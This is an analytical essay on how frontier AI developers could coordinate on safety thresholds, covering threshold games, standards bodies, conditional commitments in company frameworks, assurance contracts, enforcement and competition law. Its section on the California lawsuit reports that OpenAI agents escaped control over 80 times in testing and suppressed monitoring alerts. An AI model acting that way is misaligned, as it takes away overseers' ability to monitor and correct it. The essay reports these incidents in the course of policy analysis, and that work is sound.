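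In a close race, a cautious developer's safety may depend more on its nearest rival's attitude to risk than on its own. This gives cautious developers a strong reason to want a shared minimum standard, even if it requires nothing new of them.

### Experiments with a catastrophic threshold

Economists and psychologists have studied a related problem in laboratory games, usually with climate change in mind. Each player in a group decides how much of their money to pay into a common fund, and everyone suffers a large loss if the fund falls short of a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, used this kind of game to study how uncertainty about dangerous climate change affects cooperation.

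A simplified version of the game shows why uncertainty about the threshold matters. Ten players have $10 each to contribute to a fund, and each loses a further $15 if the fund falls short of the threshold. If they know the threshold is $50 and each plans to give $5, a player who gives $4 instead saves $1 but loses $15. No player gains by giving less, so the players only have to coordinate.

Suppose instead that the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $100. A player who holds back $1 then makes the loss only one percentage point more likely, which costs that player 15 cents on average, so a selfish player keeps the dollar. But paying it would have saved the ten players $1.50 between them. If they all do this, they all end up worse off than if everyone had paid.

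Cooperation stops being in each player's interest at some point between these cases, which in this version is when the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of $15. If the range is $10, holding back a dollar costs a player $1.50 on average, so cooperation can hold. If the range is $20, it costs 75 cents and cooperation breaks down. Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less. If the loss could be anything from $10 to $20, a player who goes by the average would behave exactly as before.

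*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that in laboratory experiments, groups that know the threshold can coordinate to stay on the safe side of it, but when the threshold is uncertain, coordination collapses and catastrophe is "all but guaranteed". Players still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether there is a dividing line between successful coordination and collapse, and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty around it. Groups do worse still when they don't know the odds of different thresholds, though it helps if some players signal early that they will contribute and share the burden fairly.

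In the favourable case that Barrett describes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the threat of catastrophe enforces the agreement, because a country that breaks it brings the catastrophe on itself. Frontier developers are in the unfavourable case, because nobody knows at which capability level or perplexity score a model becomes catastrophic. The companies can agree on an exact threshold, but passing it does not trigger a disaster, so it can't deter members as a natural threshold would unless they also agree on penalties. Better evidence about where the danger lies could help them cooperate as well as set the threshold in the right place, if it narrows the range enough.

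Unequal exposure to the loss makes cooperation harder. When researchers gave some players more money and made the poorer ones more likely to suffer the loss, cooperation collapsed, because rich players who were less at risk paid in a smaller share of their money. Players who were more sceptical about real climate change also cooperated less. In the ten-player example with a range of $10, a player who would lose $25 has good reason to pay, while one who would lose only $5 does not. Developers differ in similar ways, since the company with the most money to spend on safeguards is not necessarily the one that expects to lose most from a disaster. Hurlstone, a psychologist who reviewed these experiments, says climate negotiators should understand the effects of unequal wealth and risk, and of the prospect of reward or punishment based on reputation. Reputation may matter more to well-known companies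 than to anonymous players.

Students playing for small sums can't show how often companies will cooperate. Companies have lawyers, shareholders and years of dealings with one another, and their executives may be protecting careers as well as profits. Some of these differences should make cooperation easier and others harder. Comparisons between versions of a game are more useful because the experimenters changed only one condition. The finding about uncertain thresholds also depends on incentives that apply to large sums as much as small ones.

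### What standards committees do when members disagree

Industries often write standards by consensus. The American National Standards Institute defines consensus as substantial agreement among the interests affected, meaning more than a simple majority but not necessarily everyone. Members must also consider every objection and try to resolve it. In the five-member example, this might produce a rule at 7 after long discussion with the member at 9.

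Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied how long such discussions take at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the technical standards the internet runs on. He used records from 1993 to 2003, when many companies joined what had been an organisation dominated by researchers. To separate time spent on disagreement from time spent on ordinary paperwork, he compared proposed standards with documents that went through the same publication process but did not need the task force's endorsement.

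Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation in a committee added 7.8 days to the time needed to agree on a standard. This participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which added roughly eight months for a typical standard. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

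Some delay is worthwhile because, in Simcoe's theoretical model, members keep improving their proposals while they talk, so a committee that waits may get a better standard. It waits too long only if members gain privately when their own proposal wins and also can't easily compensate the losers. Both conditions probably hold for safety thresholds. A developer gains if the group adopts the threshold or test that suits its models, and rivals have few easy ways to compensate one another.

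Delay is also more harmful here than in setting internet standards, where the old standard usually keeps working while engineers argue about a new one. While developers argue about a threshold, their models become more capable and each company keeps using its own rule, so the member at 9 loses nothing by talking for another year.

Simcoe notes that compatibility standards largely enforce themselves once agreed, because a company that ignores them sells products that don't work with anyone else's. But a model with weak safeguards still works alongside models with stronger ones, so a committee of AI developers could go through the same delays and still have to find a way to make members comply.

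In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe treat a deadlocked committee as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Waiting has some value because members who know their proposal is good tend to hold out longer. But the delay can do so much harm that picking a proposal at random immediately would be better. They find that letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks can work better than either waiting or picking at random, even if the outsider knows less than the members.

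The planned Standards Authority might have someone to fill that role. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026) reports that the working group considered Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science adviser, for chief executive and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist, for chair. An outside chair would be neutral only if the founding companies could not easily remove them. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, so other members might object to him casting a deciding vote.

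A consensus body also has less power over its members if they can go elsewhere. Simcoe describes a theory by the economists Lerner and Tirole in which companies take their technology to the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade customers. The Internet Engineering Task Force had few competitors, but AI developers can already choose among several groups, and the Open Secure AI Alliance could eventually offer its own standard to companies that dislike the Standards Authority's.

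Committees are only one way to reach a common standard. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, also consider letting each company choose for itself and letting everyone follow a leader. A leading AI developer could set a strict threshold and hope that large customers come to expect the same of its rivals. That would avoid the delay of a committee, but rivals have less reason to copy a costly safeguard than a popular file format.

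### Smaller clubs, tiers and payments

If a single rule for everyone would be too lax or would drive members away, the strictest developers can form a smaller club. The table compares this option with other arrangements for the five members, assuming that each member changes its level only to comply with a rule.

| Arrangement | Levels afterwards | Average | Laxest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common rule | 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5.2 | 9 |
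| Rule at 5, everyone stays | 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Rule at 5, two laxest leave | 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5.2 | 9 |
| Club of the three strictest, rule at 3 | 2, 3, 3, 7, 9 | 4.8 | 9 |
| Two tiers, with rules at 3 and 7 | 2, 3, 3, 7, 7 | 4.4 | 7 |

The club lowers the average, so it helps with harms that add up across companies. It does nothing about a weakest-link harm, because the developer at 9 carries on as before. A club can still be useful as a start if it develops tests and safeguards that others later adopt, or if governments and large customers begin to prefer its members. It can also do harm if its members lose so much business to outsiders that the laxest developers gain market share.

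Tiers keep more companies in the group. In the example, the three strictest developers accept a rule at 3 and the other two accept a rule at 7. This outcome is worse than a single rule at 5 that everyone obeys, but better than a single rule that makes the two laxest members leave. The developer that prefers 5 needs a reason to join the stricter tier, such as a certificate that customers value or a larger say in writing the rules. The public may also mistake membership of the laxer tier for proof that a company is safe.

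Strict members could also pay lax ones to move. Suppose the member at 9 would lose $3 billion by accepting a rule at 5, and the other four would gain $1 billion each. The four could pay it $3 billion and still be $1 billion better off between them. Companies would more likely offer computing power, safety tools or technical compromises than cash, since standards bodies often discourage monetary payments for fear of competition law. Such concessions may cost the giver more than they are worth to the recipient. If each dollar's worth of help were worth only 50 cents to the member at 9, the four could give up their entire $4 billion gain and cover only $2 billion of its $3 billion loss, so there would be no deal.

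Payments also reward companies for seeming lax. A member that would happily accept level 5 could claim to want 9 and ask for compensation. The others could not easily tell, because they see its published threshold and its releases but not what it would agree to if pressed. Offering help that is useful only for safety, such as a shared monitoring system, reduces the incentive to exaggerate, because a company that doesn't intend to use the help gains little by asking for it.

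## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer that would accept a stricter threshold only if its rivals did too can make a conditional commitment, a promise that binds it only if they do something comparable. Developers have brought their rivals' behaviour into their safety frameworks in three ways:

- Matching: the company must meet a strict standard once it has evidence that its rivals do.
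- Relaxing: the company must meet a strict standard from the start, but may lower it once it has evidence that a rival is less careful.
- Recommending: the company publishes a strict standard for the whole industry and binds itself to a weaker one.

Matching promises and relaxing clauses differ most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. In that case, a company with a matching promise doesn't have to do anything, while a company with a relaxing clause must keep its safeguards in full.

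### Clauses in three frameworks

Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, that its measures would reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It added that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This wording allows Google DeepMind to do less if other developers fall short, but does not require it to match them if they are careful.

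A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower the safeguards it requires for a kind of risk if it rigorously confirms that another company has developed or released a model at the High or Critical level for that risk without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. OpenAI may drop the clause in its rewrite of the framework.

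Staying stricter than one careless rival is a weak limit. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and the rival at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41, and then to 21 if the rival fell to 20. It could keep weakening its safeguards as the rival did, while always staying stricter than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition, and each of several small reductions might look harmless.

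In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends what every frontier developer should do at each threshold. It says it cannot commit to all of this alone, and it adds three promises that depend on what its competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
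|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
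| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation a race would be most likely to produce, in which at least one competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. One such competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its matching promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the table too, but it has not promised to. It also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

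### Marginal risk

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for arguments based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from other developers' existing models.

Suppose 100 people want a model's help with an attack, and one company's safeguards stop 90 of them. A rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 80 of the 90 switch to it. The company's safeguards now prevent 10 attempts instead of 90 for the same money, which is a fair argument for spending it on something else.

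But if two careful companies both accept it and drop their safeguards, they may not restore them even if the careless rival later withdraws its model. Attackers could still use either company's model, so each company could argue that restoring its own safeguards would achieve little while the other remained lax. OpenAI's clause would prevent this if both companies had adopted it and could compare their safeguards accurately, because two companies cannot each be stricter than the other.

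Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it does not use the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could change the outcome of a close decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

Anthropic relies on disclosure and approval from senior bodies. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in its decision to proceed, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. When Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and relies partly on such an argument, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It promises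 to admit when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. OpenAI must remain stricter than a careless rival, but none of these rules requires the same of Anthropic. Anthropic also describes marginal risk by reference to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", although developers could avoid some of those risks by agreeing on a common minimum standard.

### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

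Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It also promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, even if that meant stopping while others continued. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped that promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic now recommends to the industry some measures it had previously presented as unilateral commitments.

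The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is small for today's dangers and larger for future ones. It expects to meet its own recommendation for models that can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. For models that can help create new weapons, it recommends safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to get past reliably, which would probably mean security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. But it promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use.

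Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the change. Its test results had been too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND considers its fifth level of security "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from the national security community. The last reason is the strongest, because a company that promises something it cannot do alone must eventually stop indefinitely or break its word.

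Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. But Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The old promise was therefore less firm than many people thought. If a company can rewrite an unconditional promise when its rivals pull ahead, the promise is really conditional, and the company has not said in advance what the conditions are.

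None of the revisions up to July 2026 restored the old promise. In late April Anthropic authorized the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, which makes it somewhat harder for executives to decide alone what competition justifies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a policy framework for the speed of AI research.

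### The race to the bottom

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their clauses are partly intended to avoid a race to the bottom, in which competition makes every developer less careful. Anterola and colleagues want common floors for the same reason. The argument has four premises:

1. Strict safeguards cost a developer customers, time or money.
2. Rivals notice when one developer uses a weaker threshold.
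3. They weaken their own thresholds to keep up.
4. Outsiders cannot tell, so the companies do not suffer for it.

Strict safeguards can set a developer back against its rivals. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Dario Amodei called the resulting delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

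But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors don't punish delays, since they may have liked something else in the announcement or expected this delay to cost little. Anthropic also said in February that it had added its current biological safeguards at reasonable cost, but stricter safeguards for more capable models may be much more expensive.

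Developers read one another's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Rivals cannot easily see how a company applies its thresholds, because many of the tests are private. But a weaker threshold can put pressure on rivals even if they don't know it is the cause. They see that the company releases models sooner, refuses fewer requests and is winning their customers, whereas an auditor would have to find out whether weaker safeguards were the reason.

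There is less evidence that developers respond by weakening their own safeguards. The closest example is Anthropic's change of policy. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic made the change in anticipation, writing that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It weakened a promise about future models but kept its existing protections. OpenAI became stricter under pressure in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of OpenAI's research projects on Astra and cybersecurity remained paused in August until they could meet a tougher security standard.

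Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one in 2023, and that some companies later added similar filters for biological weapons. The timing does not prove that Anthropic's example was the cause, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way it could have been. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy. Recruits would find it harder to judge how a company interprets ambiguous test results, and rivals would find it harder to copy a long delay.

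Outsiders still struggle to compare companies, but they can see more than they used to. Evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can examine some of the private evidence, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose whenever it removes something from the public version of a risk report. A company that quietly became less strict would therefore run some risk of exposure. Overall, there is stronger evidence that competition puts pressure on developers' promises than that developers are already copying one another's weaker safeguards.

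### Would restraint leave the frontier to others?

Anthropic mainly defends conditional promises by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Amodei makes a version of this argument about authoritarian powers.

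Whether a pause reduces the overall risk depends on what the other developers do during it. Suppose the first very powerful model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful developer builds it and a 10% chance if a careless one does, and each developer is equally likely to build it first. The overall risk is 6%. If the careful developer pauses and its chance of being first falls to 20%, the risk rises to 8.4%. But a pause may also take some pressure off the careless developer. If that reduced the careless developer's risk from 10% to 7%, the overall risk would be 6% again, and any larger reduction would make the pause worthwhile.

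Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz uses both concessions against him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that a leading company that races towards more powerful AI makes others race too, which is a poor bargain if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, and that a company in second place could set a good example while speeding up the race less.

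The defence is also a much stronger argument against an indefinite stop than against a short delay. Anthropic accepted its six-week delay without waiting for a competitor to do the same. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to research future ones. Mathur puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so neither measure would be likely to put a Chinese developer in the lead.

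### Promises that start when enough companies sign

Conditional promises can raise standards if they solve the problem of who goes first. Anthropic's matching promise does not solve it, because the promise takes effect only when Anthropic has strong evidence that competitors are already careful. If all developers were lax and each made the same promise, none would have to improve.

An assurance contract avoids this. Each company signs a promise that takes effect for all signatories as soon as enough companies have signed. If too few sign, none of them is bound. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. The joint agreements that AI developers have signed so far don't have this condition. A company that signs the Paris call, for example, makes its promises however few others join.

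Suppose three developers, Ash, Elm and Oak, are considering a stricter threshold. Adopting it costs a developer $1 billion. Each developer that adopts it makes an industry-wide disaster less likely, which is worth $0.6 billion to each of the three. A developer that adopts it also loses $1 billion of business to each one that doesn't. The table compares the results with what happens if nobody adopts the threshold.

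| Developers that adopt it | Each strict developer | Each lax developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | $0 |
| One | −$2.4 billion | +$1.6 billion |
| Two | −$0.8 billion | +$3.2 billion |
| Three | +$0.8 billion | n/a |

If they decide separately, each does better by staying lax whatever the others do, so nobody adopts the threshold and all three miss a gain of $0.8 billion. If they can instead sign a contract that takes effect only when all three have signed, a developer that signs loses nothing if another refuses, and all three gain if everyone signs and keeps the promise.

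An agreement could also make strict safeguards less demanding. Anthropic recommends that a developer protect its model weights against the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another.

The contract fails if the developers cannot verify one another's conduct. Oak could secretly go back to its old threshold and gain $3.2 billion instead of $0.8 billion, while Ash and Elm would each lose $0.8 billion. If the only consequence of being caught is that the contract ends at once and everyone returns to zero, Oak has reason to keep its promise only if the others have more than a 75% chance of catching it. If Ash intends to keep its own promise but believes that each of the others has more than a 25% chance of cheating, it should expect to lose money by signing.

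The contract also fails if one important developer stays out. If it requires three signatures and Oak never signs, it never takes effect. Ash and Elm could require only two signatures, but each would then lose $0.8 billion. They could afford to go ahead without Oak only if each lost less than $0.2 billion of business to Oak, perhaps because Oak's models were much worse. The contract should therefore name the developers that must sign, because the required number of signatures could be reached without the most important developer.

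A law could bind Oak without its signature, at least within one country. Amodei's latest proposals for legislation would let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases if the risk was unacceptable. Governments would have to coordinate to bind developers abroad. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that in September OpenAI called for international standards, partly because they would help solve collective action problems.

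Ash and Elm could also start without Oak while it was far behind and let their promises lapse if it caught up, much as Anthropic's promise to delay ends when it loses its lead. They would have to agree in advance how to measure the gap. Otherwise, a member that wanted to leave could claim that Oak had caught up.

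## Enforcement, exit and competition law

Ash and Elm gain from a contract with Oak only if Oak keeps it, and Oak is more likely to keep it if it would lose a lot by breaking it. Real developers have no binding common threshold. As of early December 2026, the penalties they face are mostly for breaking legal duties or promises each company made separately, and a company can abandon most joint pledges with no penalty except damage to its reputation.

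### What a member could lose

| Sanction | How it works | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | An evaluator or the group reports the breach | METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without prior approval; the White House Accord does not require companies to publish audits |
| Expulsion | The group ends the company's membership | No group has a binding common threshold to enforce this way |
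| Fines | The group or a public authority demands payment | The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 provide for fines; the industry's joint agreements do not |
| Loss of customers | Buyers switch to a rival or make compliance a condition of purchase | Each buyer decides |
| Loss of insurance | An insurer refuses cover or charges more | No joint agreement ties insurance to compliance |
| Legal action | A public authority asks a court to order changes | California has sued OpenAI, and the court has not ruled |

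The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum under the AI Act would be $1.5 billion. A company can't escape either fine by leaving an industry group, because neither depends on membership. A developer that withdraws from the EU's Code of Practice must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

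Publicity is the easiest penalty to impose, because it requires only someone who knows the facts and is free to publish them. But a company may decide to accept the criticism. In September Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes as a first for a major model. The decision added to pressure for a British law, but Anthropic broke no rule because the institute's testing is voluntary.

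A fine would make cheating less attractive to Oak. In the earlier example, Oak gained $0.8 billion if it kept its promise. If it secretly broke the promise, it gained $3.2 billion, or nothing if the others caught it and the contract ended. If the others have a 50% chance of catching it, a fine of more than $1.6 billion makes cheating less profitable on average than keeping the promise. If they have only a 25% chance, the fine must exceed $6.4 billion.

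Oak could refuse to pay and leave. A voluntary group therefore can't collect more from a member than membership is worth to that member, unless a law or an outside business makes leaving costly. The group could instead take a deposit from each member at signing. Members would then need to trust whoever decides whether a breach has occurred, which is difficult when the evidence is as mixed as it was for ChatGPT agent.

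### Legal action over safety promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, might be able to punish a developer for breaking a promise even if the industry did not. Federal law prohibits businesses from deceiving consumers. If a developer says it will not release a model above a threshold without certain safeguards, then secretly does so, the FTC could argue that the company misled its customers. The FTC has used this reasoning against companies that broke privacy promises. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

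The argument is untested for AI safety thresholds. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers' decisions. For a first offence, it can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks that order. A developer could argue that the threshold was vague or that a clause allowed it to respond to rivals. If it publicly withdrew its promise before releasing the model, there might be no deception. The FTC is therefore better able to act against secret breaches than to keep a company in an agreement.

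California is already making a similar argument in court. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His first claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, and he says the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His second claim is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a community. That claim could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

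In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California wants the court to order changes at the company, make it give up profits from any misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher, because California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation. Even then, a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

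OpenAI says it takes misalignment seriously and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A common minimum standard would give courts something to compare a developer's conduct with, but meeting it would not guarantee a successful defence. Since a 1932 decision about tugboats without working radios, American courts have accepted in negligence cases that a whole industry's usual practice can be careless.

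The suit may also discourage companies from disclosing problems. The 80 cases came from OpenAI's own reports, and Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A company that expects its reports to appear in a complaint has a reason to write fewer of them, which would deprive other developers of warnings. Staying quiet has legal risks too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states are demanding more information about the same incident.

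### How four other industries enforce common rules

Firms lose the most by leaving FINRA, the model for the planned Standards Authority. American law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities without prior SEC review. The court thought a private body probably could not lawfully use such power without government review.

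Even with these powers, FINRA has not eliminated misconduct. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied American advisers' records from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of these found new ones in the industry within a year. The study does not estimate how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA, but it shows that firms may hire people whose offences are on public record, so publicity alone may not be enough.

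The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations relies more on pressure from peers. All American companies that run commercial reactors belong to it. Its inspection teams, which include engineers from other operators, visit each plant about every two years. Executives learn one another's grades in private. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and uses the grades in setting premiums.

The institute also has the backing of a government regulator. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting adequate changes. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board to act, and senior executives left.

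American reactors now have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in 1980, and their output rose from under 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and later changes in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep reactors running. Most nuclear operators were also regional monopolies at the time, which made it easier for them to share information than it is for AI developers, who sell to the same customers.

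The chemical industry tried a version with weaker penalties. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that all its members had to adopt. At first it had no outside certification and no explicit penalties for members that did little to follow them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members between 1987 and 1996. They suggest that companies could join for the reputation without putting the principles into practice.

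Later research partly supports this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that joining raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that joining reduced accidents by about 69%. Both studies cover 1988 to 2001, before the association required outside certification. One plausible explanation is that an accident damages the owner's plant and hurts its workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, AI developers may follow voluntary rules more faithfully when the rules protect their own customers than when they protect strangers.

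The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has the rule most like a common capability threshold. Its members, which make DNA to order, have agreed since 2009 to screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens and to check who is buying. A customer they turn away can try a non-member, which may charge less because it does not pay for screening.

Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported disguising orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and receiving fragments from 36 of 38 suppliers, including consortium members. The fragments were not a working virus, but the experiment shows why a group needs outsiders to test its safeguards. A rule requiring AI developers to have a biological filter could fail in the same way.

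| Industry body | What frontier AI has in common with it | What frontier AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | A few large companies and many smaller ones, with expert outside reviewers | Compulsory membership and an agency that reviews penalties |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | One company's accident could damage all the others, and evaluators now work inside two companies | A shared insurer and an American regulator with clear power to stop operations |
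| Responsible Care | Companies can gain a good name by joining a pledge | Outside certification of a common standard, which the chemical industry later added |
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Misuse can shift to the least careful supplier | A common rule that all members have agreed to apply |

### How competition law treats safety agreements

Some of the agreements developers are considering could themselves be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, by a law firm, explains how courts distinguish reasonable restraints from unreasonable ones. A court considering a safety agreement would in effect ask three questions:

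1. Did the companies agree on something? A developer that delays a model by its own decision has made no agreement.
2. Did they agree simply to limit what they sell or produce? Such an agreement is usually illegal "per se", which means that the court does not consider whether it had good effects.
3. If not, do its benefits to competition outweigh its harms? Courts call this the rule of reason, and it usually applies when a restriction is part of some legitimate joint work.

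The table applies these questions to different kinds of cooperation. The last column gives only the likely risk, because courts decide on the facts of each case.

| What companies agree on | What each still decides alone | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities and attempts at misuse | Its products, prices and release dates | Low, if they leave out commercial plans |
| Using the same tests | What to do about the results | Fairly low, if the tests are open and relevant |
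| Meeting a common floor for safeguards | When to release, once its safeguards are good enough | Moderate, and higher if the rule keeps rivals out |
| Delaying releases or stopping at a common limit | Much less about how fast to improve its products | High, because a court may see a limit on output |

Common tests leave companies free to compete. If two developers use the same biology test, each can still try to build the better model and release it first. If they agree to wait six months before releasing their models, customers lose the benefit of that competition, even if the delay makes everyone safer. OpenAI's proposal for a perplexity limit would be in the last row if companies adopted it by private agreement. Holland & Knight also describe a mixed case, in which a model that reaches a certain capability must pass alignment checks before its developer can continue. This requirement resembles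 a common floor, but it would work as a common limit if nobody yet knew how to pass the checks.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers from competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned members from competing for work on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who say that racing makes them careless would be making a similar argument, though they might argue that a temporary safety measure differs from a permanent ban on price competition.

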